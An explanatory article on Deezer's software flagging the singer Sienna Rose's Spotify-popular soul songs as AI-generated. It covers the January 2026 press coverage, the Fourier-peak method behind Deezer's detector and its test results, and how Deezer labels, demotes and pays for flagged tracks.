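# Deezer's flagging of Sienna Rose's music as AI-generated

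## Sienna Rose and the reports of January 2026

Sienna Rose is the name on a catalogue of soft soul ballads that drew millions of listeners on Spotify in the winter of 2025–26. In January 2026, Deezer, a competing streaming service, told journalists that its software had flagged many of her albums and songs as AI-generated. At the time, three of her songs were in one of Spotify's charts, and her Spotify biography did not mention AI.

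Spotify and Deezer both stream recorded music, take in new tracks from record companies and distributors, and use software and their own staff to choose what a listener might hear next. Deezer is French and much the smaller of the two. It has also campaigned publicly about AI music. According to the music site Stereogum, Deezer estimated in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 AI-generated uploads a day, or 34% of all its new music.

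Most of that music comes from music generators such as Suno and Udio. A user types a description, such as a slow soul song about rain for a female voice, and the program returns a finished recording with vocals. Music is fully AI-generated when a generator produces the voice and all the instruments, even if a person contributed a lot to it. For instance, the poet Telisha "Nikki" Jones writes the lyrics for an act called Xania Monet and uses Suno to turn them into songs. AI-assisted music is a looser category, in which people sing, play or produce the record and use AI for part of the work, such as cleaning up a vocal take.

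A flag is the result that Deezer's software records when it detects a track as AI-generated, while a label is the notice that listeners see on the page of a track, album or artist. According to Headphonesty's *A Breakout Pop Artist Went Viral With 2.7 Million Fans* (2026), Deezer began using its detection system in January 2025 and added public tags in June, so for about five months it had flags but no labels. Stereogum could later find a label on only one Sienna Rose album, although Deezer was confirming flags on many at the time.

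### The account in mid-January

The Spotify biography described an anonymous singer of neo-soul, a style that mixes classic soul with modern R&B, but gave no life story. Its prose was promotional, and The A.V. Club's *The hottest neo-soul artist on Spotify doesn’t exist* quoted a passage comparing the songs to "quiet confessions wrapped in melody". The music is smooth singing over jazzy guitar and gentle rhythms, similar enough to Norah Jones or Alicia Keys that a casual listener would group it with them. Some people heard it without looking for it. One TikTok user, who listened to the British singer Olivia Dean "all the time", said that Spotify's recommendations had started to play what she took to be AI artists once her own playlists ran out.

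Reports give different figures for Sienna Rose's Spotify audience because it was growing while the press was asking whether she existed. Spotify's monthly listener count is the number of different people who played at least one of an artist's songs in the previous 28 days. On 14 January, Consequence's *An AI Artist Has Three Songs in Spotify Viral 50* gave 2.7 million. By 18 January, the figure was above 3.1 million in VOI's *The Mystery of Sienna Rose*, an Indonesian report, and The Star's *Is your new favourite singer AI?*, from Malaysia, gave more than 3.2 million at about the same time. The highest exact figure from these weeks is 3.6 million, in TechRadar's *We think it’s vitally important to be transparent with listeners*. Some of the later listeners presumably came because of the dispute.

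The three songs were "Into the Blue", "Safe With You" and "Where Your Warmth Begins". They were in the American edition of the Viral 50, Spotify's list of songs that are spreading fast. Several outlets called this "the Spotify top 50", which is a different list and harder to enter because it ranks songs by number of plays. "Into the Blue", the most popular of the three, had passed five million plays since its release in September 2025.

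Eastern Eye's *Is Sienna Rose, the popular singer with no public face*, a British weekly's summary of the case, put the music's income at around £2,000 a week, while Geo News' *Who's Sienna Rose?*, drawing on British tabloids, put it at £2,000 a day. iMusician's *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists*, an article from a company that distributes music to streaming services, cites another AI act that made about £123,000 from 45 million Spotify plays, or a little over a quarter of a penny per play. At that rate, earning £2,000 would take about 730,000 plays. "Into the Blue" averaged a little over 300,000 plays a week between late September and mid-January. With the rest of the catalogue added, the weekly estimate looks about right for the period as a whole, and the daily estimate could be right only at the peak, if at all.

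Even the size of the catalogue is uncertain. Geo News lists a six-track release called *Velvet Embrace* in September 2025, an eight-track one in October, the nine-track *The Shape of Tenderness* in November and a ten-track album, *Honey On The Moon*, in December. These total 33 tracks, while iMusician counted 36. The BBC found at least 45 tracks uploaded between 28 September and 5 December, and Consequence reported ten albums between September and December. The sources were probably counting different versions of the catalogue. Consequence reported that whoever ran the account had removed older albums from Spotify, where the artist had first appeared as a red-haired woman with an acoustic guitar, but that the streaming service Tidal still carried them. A phrase like "most of her albums" could therefore refer to different sets of albums on Spotify and Tidal, and Deezer's catalogue may differ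 from both.

The reports also disagree on when she began. VOI dates her first single, "Light on My Skin", to 9 February 2024, and The Star also puts her debut in that year. Other accounts start with the September 2025 release. Nearly everything people were listening to in January 2026 came from the later period.

### How the story came out

Stereogum noted that listeners had been speculating about AI since 2025, and The Star traced the allegations back to Sienna Rose's 2024 debut. A post by the American actress and singer Selena Gomez turned the dispute among listeners into news. On 12 January, she shared pictures from the Golden Globes, the film and television awards, on Instagram with "Where Your Warmth Begins" as the soundtrack. The post received 1.3 million likes.

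The next day a user on X complained that an AI artist had three songs in a Spotify chart, that apparently nobody realized this, and that Gomez had just posted one of the songs. By 14 January the song was no longer on the Instagram post. Consequence was unsure whether Gomez or someone on her staff had removed it, but reported that the removal happened around the time the questions began to spread.

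Rolling Stone published its article on 14 January, with a headline to the effect that all signs pointed to AI. It was the first of the reports to cite Deezer. According to Stereogum's account the same day, the company confirmed that its system was flagging "many" of her albums and songs as AI. Until then, the case had rested on what people thought they could hear and see, but Deezer had run software on its copies of the recordings.

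The timing helped the story spread. Bandcamp, an online shop where musicians sell directly to fans, announced a ban on AI-generated music the same week. In Sweden, a chart-topping song had just been removed after journalists discovered that its artist did not exist.

The BBC followed with its own report on 17 January. Deezer told the BBC much the same as it had told Rolling Stone, but the BBC added the count of 45 tracks, a response from Spotify, and an explanation of the detection method from Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, a senior research scientist at Deezer. The BBC also contacted the record companies connected with the songs. Much of the coverage in other countries over the following days retold this one report.

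The technology news site TechRadar later got its own comment from Deezer, which said that "the majority of Sienna Rose's albums on Deezer are detected and clearly tagged". This is a somewhat stronger claim than Deezer's earlier one about "many" albums. TechRadar's article is undated, but it cites the BBC's count of the songs, so it came after the BBC's report.

Within a week or two, Deezer had confirmed to three newsrooms that the music was AI-generated. These confirmations amount to a single piece of evidence because they all rested on the same software, and neither Rolling Stone nor the BBC is reported to have run the songs through a second detector. The dozens of articles repeating Deezer's statement add no further evidence.

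The coverage also conflated the claim that a generator produced the recordings with the claim that Sienna Rose does not exist. TechRadar reported that some listeners took her for a real woman who used AI to make her songs, while more believed that the whole persona was artificial. The A.V. Club claimed in its headline that she does not exist. Eastern Eye allowed that she might be a real singer hiding behind a pseudonym or caught in a contract dispute, and The Star wrote that it remained unclear whether she was AI. Deezer's software examines audio, so its result is direct evidence about how the recordings were made but only indirect evidence about whether she exists, since a real person can present generated songs as her own.

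### The record companies and the account's reply

Several of the songs appeared to be linked to Broke, a small American record company known for turning viral acts into stars. Its website did not list Sienna Rose among its artists, but it did list Haven, who had caused a row in 2025 with a song that used a copy of the British singer Jorja Smith's voice. That track was taken down, a human singer re-recorded the vocal, and the new version reached the UK Top 10. The episode explains why reporters took an interest in Broke, but it is not evidence of how "Into the Blue" was made.

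A second company, Nostalgic Records, did list her. Its description called her "a storyteller of the heart" and "London-based", which is about the only checkable detail in it. The first phrase also ends the promotional text that Geo News quoted in its account of her releases, so the description and her artist profile were probably based on the same copy.

The BBC contacted both companies, but neither had explained who she was by the time the first reports appeared. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a record company may license a song from a distributor without ever meeting the performer, and a company that did know who she was would have had commercial reasons to say nothing.

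*Honey On The Moon* also features Let Babylon Burn, a Norwegian reggae act whose Spotify biography mentions "AI-enhanced creativity". The Sun, a British tabloid, reported a belief that one person was behind both acts, and Geo News repeated the claim, which remains unconfirmed. The shared album is a reason to suspect a connection, but artists who have never met often appear on each other's records.

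Social media accounts under the name "siennarosely" began to post videos of a young woman. In one, captioned "just had to address this", she responded to the claim that she did not exist by saying, "I feel real." TechRadar found that the TikTok version had 2.3 million views, although the account had only 3,867 followers. The Instagram copy had disappeared by the time iMusician published its article. According to iMusician, the accounts also posted about looking forward to performing the songs and hinted at a tour in 2026.

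These accounts may not have belonged to whoever was uploading the music. The Straits Times, the Singapore newspaper whose article The Star carried, had found her Instagram page deactivated, but TechRadar and iMusician watched videos on an Instagram account in her name. The owner may have reopened the page, or someone may have started a new one; TechRadar wrote only of accounts "claiming to be her". Even if the video did come from the uploader, it was an odd denial. The woman in it addressed whether she was real, but in the passages quoted by iMusician and District Magazine, an Irish culture magazine, she did not say that she had sung the songs or who had played on them. A few seconds of unaccompanied singing at a live event would have done far more to settle the matter.

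By September, the Spotify profile had about 438,000 monthly listeners, roughly an eighth of its January high, according to RouteNote (2026), another music distributor. RouteNote knew of no widely verified singer who had come forward as the voice. In December, *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) described a leaked record-company study that listed Sienna Rose among the AI acts whose releases could carry an AI label on one streaming service and none on another.

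## How Deezer's software recognises generated audio

Deezer's detector analyses a track's audio, so the missing biography and the unusual number of releases played no part in its results for Sienna Rose. Deezer scientist Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal told the BBC, in remarks reprinted by The Star, that the generating software "introduces errors" when it "adds all the layers and the instruments". People cannot hear these errors, he said, but "they're easy to spot if you do a few mathematical operations". Eastern Eye added that the errors act like a fingerprint and can point to the program that made the track.

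Meseguer-Brocal had already co-written a paper that sets out the mathematical operations, *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025). It showed that a common design of music generator leaves narrow, regularly spaced peaks in the spectrum of its output. The paper, from Deezer's research department, won the best paper award at ISMIR 2025, the main academic conference on the computer analysis of music.

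In the paper, the errors come from the layers of the neural network that builds the sound wave. The word "layers" in the BBC interview could instead suggest that they appear when the program stacks a vocal on top of a guitar. But the network handles the whole mix at once, so a solo voice should carry the errors as much as a full band does.

### The hiss on the recordings

Some listeners had an audible clue, a faint hiss that runs through songs such as "Under the Rain" and "Breathe Again". Meseguer-Brocal was describing errors that nobody can hear, but Eastern Eye, in an article that closely retold the BBC's report, confused them with the hiss. After describing the hiss, the article explained that Suno and Udio begin with static and gradually shape it into music, then said that Deezer finds such songs easy to spot because of this "noise".

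The explanation about static also concerns a different part of the process. Some generators start from random noise to determine what the music will be, but the peaks in the paper arise later, when a program converts the result into a sound wave. Afchar and colleagues found these peaks even when they passed existing human recordings through this kind of converter, which involved no generation from static.

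In a spectrum, hiss spreads over a wide range of frequencies and raises the general level, while each peak sits at one frequency and stands out above its neighbours. The published detector subtracts the general level before it looks for peaks, which should remove most of a steady hiss. This matters because tape, microphones and guitar amplifiers also hiss, and producers of retro soul sometimes add hiss on purpose.

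The hiss on "Under the Rain" may still share a cause with the peaks. The paper notes that the effect can be heard in music as a hissing noise, and it cites earlier researchers who heard "pitched noise" in synthesised audio. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) makes a slightly more cautious claim than Meseguer-Brocal did, describing the artefacts as "usually inaudible". Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the hiss, however. Hearing it is a reason for suspicion, but is not the same as repeating Deezer's test.

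### Where the peaks come from

Digital audio is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the shape of the sound wave. Music files usually have 44,100 or 48,000 samples per second. The highest frequency a file can hold is half this sampling rate. At 44,100 samples per second, the limit is 22,050 Hz, slightly above what people can hear.

Producing so many numbers one at a time would be slow. Many generators therefore start with a compact description of the music, with far fewer values per second, and use a neural network called a decoder to expand it into a full recording. The decoder often comes from a neural codec, a program that compresses audio into such descriptions and reconstructs it from them. Encodec and DAC are two codecs with public code.

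A decoder expands the description in stages. At each stage, a layer multiplies the number of values by a small whole number called the stride, written *k*. The usual tool for this is a transposed convolution, which Afchar and colleagues also call a deconvolution. It has the same effect as two simple operations:

1. The layer inserts *k* − 1 zeros between each value and the next.
2. It replaces every number in the longer list with a weighted sum of the numbers around it. The weights form a short list called the kernel, often three, five or seven numbers long, which the network learned during training.

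The inserted zeros cause the peaks. Suppose the incoming values are 1, 1, 1, 1. A constant signal doesn't vibrate, so its spectrum contains only a peak at 0 Hz. With a stride of 4, the zeros turn it into 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. This is a regular series of clicks, which has a pitch. If the original list had *fₛ* values per second, there are now *fₛ* clicks per second, and the spectrum has peaks at *fₛ* and its multiples as well as at 0 Hz.

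The values inside a real decoder vary, but their average is rarely zero. Neural networks commonly add a fixed number to a layer's output, and many also replace negative values with zero, which raises the average. This average behaves like the constant signal in the example. Inserting zeros between the values also copies the rest of the spectrum, but music and the signals inside these networks tend to have most of their energy near 0 Hz, so the copies of that peak stand out.

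A layer of stride *k* that receives *fₛ* values per second outputs *k* × *fₛ* values per second, so the spectrum of its output runs up to half that rate. The peaks fall at 0, *fₛ*, 2*fₛ* and so on up to this limit, which makes ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 peaks, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

For example, a final layer with *k* = 4 and *fₛ* = 11,025 Hz outputs 44,100 samples per second and produces peaks at 0, 11,025 and 22,050 Hz. If an earlier layer with a stride of 2 received 5,512.5 values per second, it has already put peaks at 0 and 5,512.5 Hz into the final layer's input. The final layer copies both, which adds peaks at 5,512.5 and 16,537.5 Hz to the finished audio, making five peaks spaced 5,512.5 Hz apart.

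Each further layer copies all the peaks from earlier layers, and Afchar and colleagues call the pattern fractal-like. The number of peaks for a whole decoder is half the product of its strides, rounded down, plus one. Encodec has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, whose product is 320, so the formula gives 161 peaks. In the version of Encodec that produces 48,000 samples per second, the peaks are 150 Hz apart.

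The strides are part of the network's design and determine where the peaks can appear, regardless of which songs the developers used for training, so the peaks can serve as a fingerprint. Deezer describes the artefacts as unique to each generator. That claim is somewhat stronger than the theory supports, because two generators that used the same decoder would leave peaks in the same places.

Training could in principle remove the peaks. In the example with a stride of 4, a kernel of 1, 1, 1, 1 would fill every gap with a copy of the preceding value, which would restore the constant signal and remove the extra peaks. Afchar and colleagues mention this exception. They argue that a kernel with only a few adjustable numbers can raise or lower broad regions of the spectrum but is unlikely to cancel every peak. This argument is plausible but weaker than their derivation of where the peaks fall.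 The derivation also leaves out several common parts of real networks, such as connections that skip over layers, and they use experiments to show that the peaks persist when those parts are present.

A developer can also avoid inserting zeros by having the network interpolate, which fills the gaps with values between the neighbouring ones. The paper states that its results carry over to linear interpolation, where the filled-in values lie on a straight line. That seems too strong, because a straight line between two equal values is flat, so a constant signal would stay constant and produce no clicks. Earlier researchers cited in the paper recommended interpolation to reduce the artefact. It tends to dull the high frequencies, which is one reason developers use it less. The peaks come from a popular design choice, so a future generator could be built without them.

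People who work on AI images had known since 2016 about a visual version of the problem, a faint grid in generated pictures called the checkerboard artefact. Some audio researchers had also noticed the problem. ISMIR published comments from four reviewers alongside *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*. One wanted the paper rejected, partly because of this earlier work, while the other three were enthusiastic. In the joint review, the reviewers asked for the paper to make clear that its contribution was using a known effect to detect generated music.

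### How the published detector uses them

The peaks are small, and in any short passage the notes of the music would hide them. The detector in the 2025 paper brings them out in four steps:

1. It divides the recording into short windows, calculates the spectrum of each and averages the results over the length of the track. Notes come and go, so over several minutes they blur into a fairly smooth slope. The peaks stay at the same frequencies throughout and survive the averaging.
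2. It draws a baseline along the bottom of the averaged curve and subtracts it. What remains is whatever sticks up above the slope.
3. It keeps only the range from 5 to 16 kHz. Below this range there is too much melody, and above it MP3 compression has often removed the sound.
4. It applies logistic regression, a simple statistical method for sorting things into two classes. The method multiplies the height of the curve at each frequency by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In training, frequencies where a generator leaves peaks tend to acquire positive weights, and the frequencies between them negative ones.

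In the five-peak example, only the peaks at 5,512.5 and 11,025 Hz would fall within the range the detector keeps. Of Encodec's 161 peaks, 73 would fall within that range.

One reviewer found the description of the second step hard to follow and asked how long the windows were. A later paper from the engineering school École Centrale de Lyon and Deezer, *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), specifies windows of 16,384 samples. At 44,100 samples per second, this window can separate frequencies about 3 Hz apart, which is fine enough to pick out a narrow peak. The researchers mainly wanted the detector to work on sped-up or slowed-down audio, a weakness of the 2025 version. They also trained it on songs from Suno v5, a more recent generator than any in the original tests, and the trained weights showed peaks near 8 kHz and 11.2 kHz.

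The detector has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 20 million in SpecTTTra, a competing system that uses the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Because the detector is small, it takes little computing power to run on a large catalogue, and a person can look up which frequencies led to a particular result. A musician who disputed a flag could in principle ask to see the frequency peaks behind it.

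Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, said in a summer 2026 interview with TechRadar, *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, that his team started in 2022 by trying "to do AI to capture AI". They simplified their method once they understood the mathematics of the generators, and found that "plain signal processing" could detect the artefacts of most models. Moussallam thought the first version went into use in September 2023, but Deezer's announcements give January 2025. On either date, the detector had been running for about a year or more when reporters asked about Sienna Rose.

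### What the experiments found

If the theory is right, retraining a decoder on different music should leave its peaks in the same places. To test this, Afchar and colleagues trained the codec DAC four times with the same design. They trained two versions on the same collection of songs but with different random starting values, and the other two on two other collections. They then passed test recordings through each version and compared the averaged spectra after removing the baseline.

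The peaks appeared at the same frequencies in all four, though their heights differed slightly. One of the collections contained only audio sampled at 16,000 Hz, so that version could be compared only up to 8 kHz. The experiment covered a single codec, but it tested the claim directly, and it is hard to see how the training music could have produced the same pattern from three separate collections.

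The researchers next tested whether the peaks were enough to tell generated audio from real audio. In one experiment, they ran human-made tracks through DAC, Encodec and a third program, Musika!, to produce reconstructed versions of each track. The detector correctly classified 99.87% of the originals, 99.68% of the DAC versions, 99.81% of the Encodec versions and 99.97% of the Musika! versions.

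This set-up came from an earlier Deezer study, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), which had reached 99.8% accuracy with a larger neural network. *AI-music detection study*, the notes to the study's code, explains that a detector trained on generated pop and human-made music of all kinds might learn to detect pop instead. When both versions of a track contain the same song, the detector can only learn to recognise the trace of the decoder. The researchers also checked that a detector trained in this way could recognise music generated from text prompts.

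Suno's and Udio's decoders are not public, so the researchers could not compare the peaks with the decoders' design. They trained the detector on Suno v3.5 and Udio 130 tracks from SONICS, a collection of about 50,000 tracks from the two services. They then tested it on these versions and on three others that were not used in training. The table compares the results with those that the SONICS paper reports for SpecTTTra.

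| Tracks | In the training data? | Fourier detector, % correct | SpecTTTra, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | Yes | 99.97 | 99 |
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100.00 | 100 |
| Suno v3 | No | 100.00 | 96 |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.90 | 78 |
| Udio 130 | Yes | 100.00 | 100 |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.83 | 96 |

A detector trained on one version of Suno recognised two others almost perfectly, which fits the theory if Suno kept a similar decoder. With Udio 32, it missed about 60% of the tracks. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio changed its decoder between the two versions, which would also fit the theory, but they could not confirm this. SpecTTTra recognised 96% of the same tracks, so it must have picked up some other trace.

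There are two reasons to be careful with the perfect scores. SONICS did not supply its human-made tracks, for copyright reasons, so the researchers used songs from a different archive. The human-made tracks then no longer matched the generated ones in content or history, and the detector could have benefited from differences unrelated to generation. The audio was also sampled at only 16,000 Hz, so the researchers had to use the range from 1 to 8 kHz, which contains more melody and lacks the upper peaks.

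The detector's learned weights show clear patterns of peaks for DAC, Encodec and Suno. For the other programs, the pattern is fuzzy, even though the detector still works. One reviewer asked why it does so well without visible peaks, a question the paper leaves for later research. The explanation by transposed convolution is therefore better supported for Suno than for Udio, regardless of the detector's scores on each.

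In all of these experiments, the detector looks for traces of a decoder, which do not show who wrote a song or whether a person first sang it. The reconstructed tracks in the first accuracy test were human performances, and the detector correctly detected that software had rebuilt them. A producer who cleaned up a real vocal with a tool containing a similar decoder might leave similar traces. Moussallam told TechRadar that Deezer was starting to see "very strong markers of AI" spread into human creations, as more artists work with these tools.

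### The system that Deezer runs

The software that flagged Sienna Rose's music is related to the published detector but not identical to it. In *AI-Music Detection* (Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues, 2025), the notes to the Fourier paper's code, the researchers call their method a component of the production tool. They add that the tool has several layers the paper leaves out, that Deezer keeps improving it, and that its results can differ significantly from those of the public code.

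The published method is easy to confuse with Deezer's own system. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of detectors, lists the method as "Deezer" and notes that the company has deployed it. The scores are for the public code, and Deezer's own system may do better or worse on the same tracks.

According to The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026), Deezer trained its production system on 94 million songs, far more than the experiments used. Deezer claims that the system wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks. The published detector made about three such errors per 10,000 in the Suno and Udio test and 13 in the test with codecs. If Deezer's figure is right, the additional layers, the larger training set or a stricter threshold must explain the difference.

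Deezer applied for two patents in December 2024 on different methods of finding the signatures of synthetic audio. The notes to the code link the applications to the research behind the Fourier paper, but Deezer's announcements do not explain how the two methods differ. The European and US patent offices published the applications in June 2026, so when Deezer confirmed the flags in January, outsiders could consult the research papers and the public code but not the applications. Even a published application describes an invention in general terms and need not reveal the thresholds or training data of the system in use.

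It is also unclear how Deezer deals with new generators. Deezer (2025) names Suno, Udio and Riffusion among the programs it covers, and says it can add almost any similar tool if it has examples of the output. This fits the published method, which needs examples to learn where the peaks are. But Deezer also says it has a more general approach that does not need separate examples for every model. Aurelien Herault, its chief innovation officer, said at the launch that other companies' detectors became much less effective on music from new models, and that Deezer had dealt with this problem. The published detector had this problem with Udio 32, so the solution is presumably part of what Deezer has not explained.

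Deezer acknowledged in a document that its tool focused on generators that produce a waveform directly and could detect only the output of certain programs. An NPR report carried by GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, mentioned the document in August 2025. Some generators instead create a spectrogram, a picture of how the spectrum changes over time, and then convert it into sound. A reviewer of the Fourier paper had asked whether its analysis applied to them. Liu and colleagues describe Riffusion as a generator of this kind, yet Deezer lists it among the programs it detects. Either the commercial version works differently or Deezer has another way to recognise it.

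Moussallam said the production system detects markers of AI generation and measures their strength. Deezer flags an album when the markers are strong enough for the company to be confident "that it's been AI generated at some point". He said the system cannot tell whether the markers come from the voice or the instruments. In the summer of 2026, his team was still researching a version that would examine each part of a recording separately.

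By Moussallam's account, the software alone could not rule out that Sienna Rose's tracks have a human voice over generated instruments. But Deezer also says it does not typically tag AI-assisted songs, which suggests that the flagged tracks carried strong markers throughout, as a fully generated song would.

Neither Deezer nor the press accounts of its statements appear to have published a detector score for any of her tracks. A score would show whether her songs were far above the threshold or only just over it. The Star's and Eastern Eye's accounts of the BBC interview do not name a generator either, although Deezer says its tool can identify which one made a track. The company Pex later tested her songs separately. If Deezer had published the averaged spectrum of "Into the Blue" with any peaks marked, other researchers could have checked the result. They could still produce the spectrum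 themselves, since the songs are on streaming services and Deezer allows non-commercial researchers to use its published code.

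## What a flag does to a track on Deezer

When Deezer flags a song as AI-generated, it stops recommending the song and puts a notice on the album's page, but people can still find and play it. Those were the rules in January 2026, when journalists asked about Sienna Rose. They would have applied to her most popular song, "Into the Blue", if Deezer had flagged it. The company's statement to TechRadar doesn't confirm this, because it covered most of her albums and named no songs.

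### From delivery to the album page

Record companies and distributors, rather than musicians themselves, normally deliver recordings to Deezer, which then scans them. Deezer says on its page for business customers that it receives more than 150,000 deliveries a day. The detector's announced launch was about eight months before the release of "Into the Blue", so Deezer could have flagged the song before anyone played it.

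Sienna Rose's first single may be older than Deezer's detector, but Deezer's totals suggest that the company also flags tracks already in its catalogue. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an announcement by Deezer's press contact, gives a total of 42 million flagged tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer had counted 13.4 million in 2025, which leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 120,000 a day. But the company reported only 60,000 to 90,000 AI-generated tracks arriving each day in that period. Flags on older tracks would explain the difference, though the announcement doesn't address it.

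Deezer introduced the public label on 20 June 2025 (Deezer, 2025). The notice on the album page is headed "AI-generated content". It continues, "Some tracks on this album may have been created using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Lindsey Gamble's *Deezer Becomes First Music Streaming Platform to Label Fully AI-Generated Music*).

Deezer's label refers to "some tracks", which means the company detected at least one track on the album as fully AI-generated, but not necessarily all of them, according to the questions and answers attached to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). A listener can't tell from the label whether Deezer flagged one song on a ten-track album or all ten.

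Deezer also presents labelling by album as a way to reduce errors, which is puzzling. If one flagged track is enough to label an album, a human-made album with ten tracks has ten chances of being wrongly labelled. At Deezer's claimed error rate of under one in 10,000 tracks, up to about one such album in 1,000 would carry the label. Labelling by album would reduce errors if Deezer weighed several tracks together before deciding. That would fit Moussallam's remark that Deezer flags an album when the markers are strong enough, but it is hard to reconcile with "at least one track". By labelling the album, Deezer does avoid making a claim about any particular song.

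Some listeners may not have seen the label. Users in a thread on Deezer's community forum, *Deezer just rolled out the world's first AI music tagging system* (2025), found it in the mobile apps and the web player but not in the desktop app. Deezer may have fixed this by January.

### Recommendations and playlists

Deezer told TechRadar that it "removes all fully AI-generated tracks from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists", which its staff compile.

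This rule applies to individual flagged tracks, while the label covers the whole album. If Deezer flagged nine songs on a ten-track album, it could still recommend the tenth, even though the album page carried the label.

Losing recommendations is probably the most serious consequence of a flag for an act like Sienna Rose. Spotify recommended apparent AI artists to the TikTok user who listens to Olivia Dean. On Deezer, a flagged song should not reach anyone through recommendations, however well listeners respond to it.

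The rule also applies regardless of how much human work went into a generated recording. Alexis Lanternier, Deezer's chief executive, told the Associated Press that using AI to make music was fine as long as there was an artist behind it, according to Value the Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*. But the detector can't detect whether an artist was behind a recording, so the rule would still apply to a Xania Monet song with lyrics by Telisha Jones if Deezer detected the recording as fully generated.

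### Search, artist pages and listeners' own playlists

Deezer kept flagged songs in its catalogue. In January 2026 it said only that it might consider removing them in future, and in June Deezer (2026) confirmed that AI-generated music was still available to people who wanted to hear it.

A person who searched for "Sienna Rose" on Deezer in January should have found both the songs and the artist page. The best evidence is a setting Wendel announced in October 2026 that lets users exclude AI-generated tracks, albums and "the related artists" from their search results. The setting would have no purpose if Deezer already hid them. Users in the forum thread also described blocking AI artists one at a time from the artists' own pages, so those pages were available.

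Deezer's playlist rule applies to playlists made by its staff. Listeners can put whatever they like in their own, and many bring AI-generated songs from other services. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who switched to Deezer in October 2026 had at least one such track in their playlists, up from 43% in June. A Spotify user who had saved "Into the Blue" could presumably move to Deezer and keep playing it.

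### Royalties

A flag alone did not stop Deezer from paying for a song. Lanternier told The Star's source, in the report on the detector's licensing, that the company's royalty pool is 70% of its subscriber revenue. Rights holders share this pool largely according to how often people play their music, so someone who uses bots to play a song thousands of times takes money from the other rights holders.

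Deezer excludes fraudulent plays when it detects them, whether or not AI made the music. Fraud detection is based on how a song is played, while AI detection is based on the audio. Deezer was working to combat fraud well before it labelled AI music. Its plans for a new payment model included a stricter fraud detection system and tighter rules for the companies that deliver music (Deezer, 2023).

Deezer's check for AI-generated music is easy to confuse with its check for manipulated plays. Lindsey Gamble reported in 2025 that Deezer would exclude AI-generated songs from royalty payments, but Deezer had announced only that it excluded manipulated plays. Its position was the same in January 2026, when it wrote that every fraudulent stream it detected would earn nothing, and that removing content or ending all payment for it would need "careful consideration" (Deezer, 2026).

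None of these announcements states outright that Deezer pays for genuine plays of a flagged song, but that follows from them. It also fits Lanternier's remark in November 2025, reported in a LexisNexis news summary, that paying differently for AI music would be a "massive change" and hard to carry out. So when a real person played "Into the Blue" on Deezer, the rights holder presumably earned money.

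The sums would have been small. According to Deezer, AI-generated songs account for 1% to 3% of its streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. At 85%, genuine plays of AI-generated songs would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

### Disputing a flag

A musician who thinks Deezer has flagged a track by mistake apparently has to go through the distributor that delivered it. The evidence is a forum exchange, *How does iMusician evaluate and label tracks that use AI*. In it, Rafael Elias, a Brazilian producer who records Tuvan throat singing, said that he used AI only for technical processing and that his distributor had wrongly marked his work as AI-generated. He quoted a reply from Deezer telling him to send questions about labelling to his distributor, who could then contact Deezer.

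iMusician, the distributor he was thinking of switching to, gave him a different answer. It could mark a track "no AI", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated" on delivery, but the streaming services ran their own detectors and could overrule it. Elias complained that each side was passing responsibility to the other. The two answers are compatible, though: Deezer makes the decision but prefers to discuss it with distributors. In practice, a musician then needs a distributor who is willing to argue the case.

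One exchange is weak evidence of Deezer's whole procedure, and the company may offer other routes. Listeners can report problems such as an album on the wrong artist's page, but Deezer's help page lists no option for a mistaken AI label. Sienna Rose's record company or distributor would have been the natural one to object, but none of the reports on the case mentions such an objection.

### Why Deezer restricts AI music

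Before Deezer had rules for AI music, its researchers saw AI-generated songs appearing on the service. In GBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025), Moussallam recalled that his team wondered whether the songs belonged to a new niche genre, or whether young people were switching to this kind of music. By August 2025, he had seen no sign of either, and Deezer was receiving a great many AI-generated songs that few people played.

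Deezer reported that fully AI-generated music made up 28% of all music delivered to streaming in September 2025 (*28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated*, 2025) and 34% in November (Deezer, 2025). It reported 44% in April 2026, and in July it announced that the share had passed 50% at its peak in June.

The table combines these announcements with Deezer's figures for the other dates. The last column is calculated from the two before it. For example, if 60,000 tracks are 39% of uploads, total uploads are about 154,000, and Deezer did not flag about 94,000 of them.

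| Date | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily uploads | Other tracks per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| June 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 (peak) | 90,000 | 50% | 90,000 |

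Deezer rounds its figures, so the last column is rough. Still, it shows no clear trend, so nearly all the growth in uploads came from music that Deezer flagged. The count also depends on Deezer's own detector, which the company has been selling to others since January 2026, giving it a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem.

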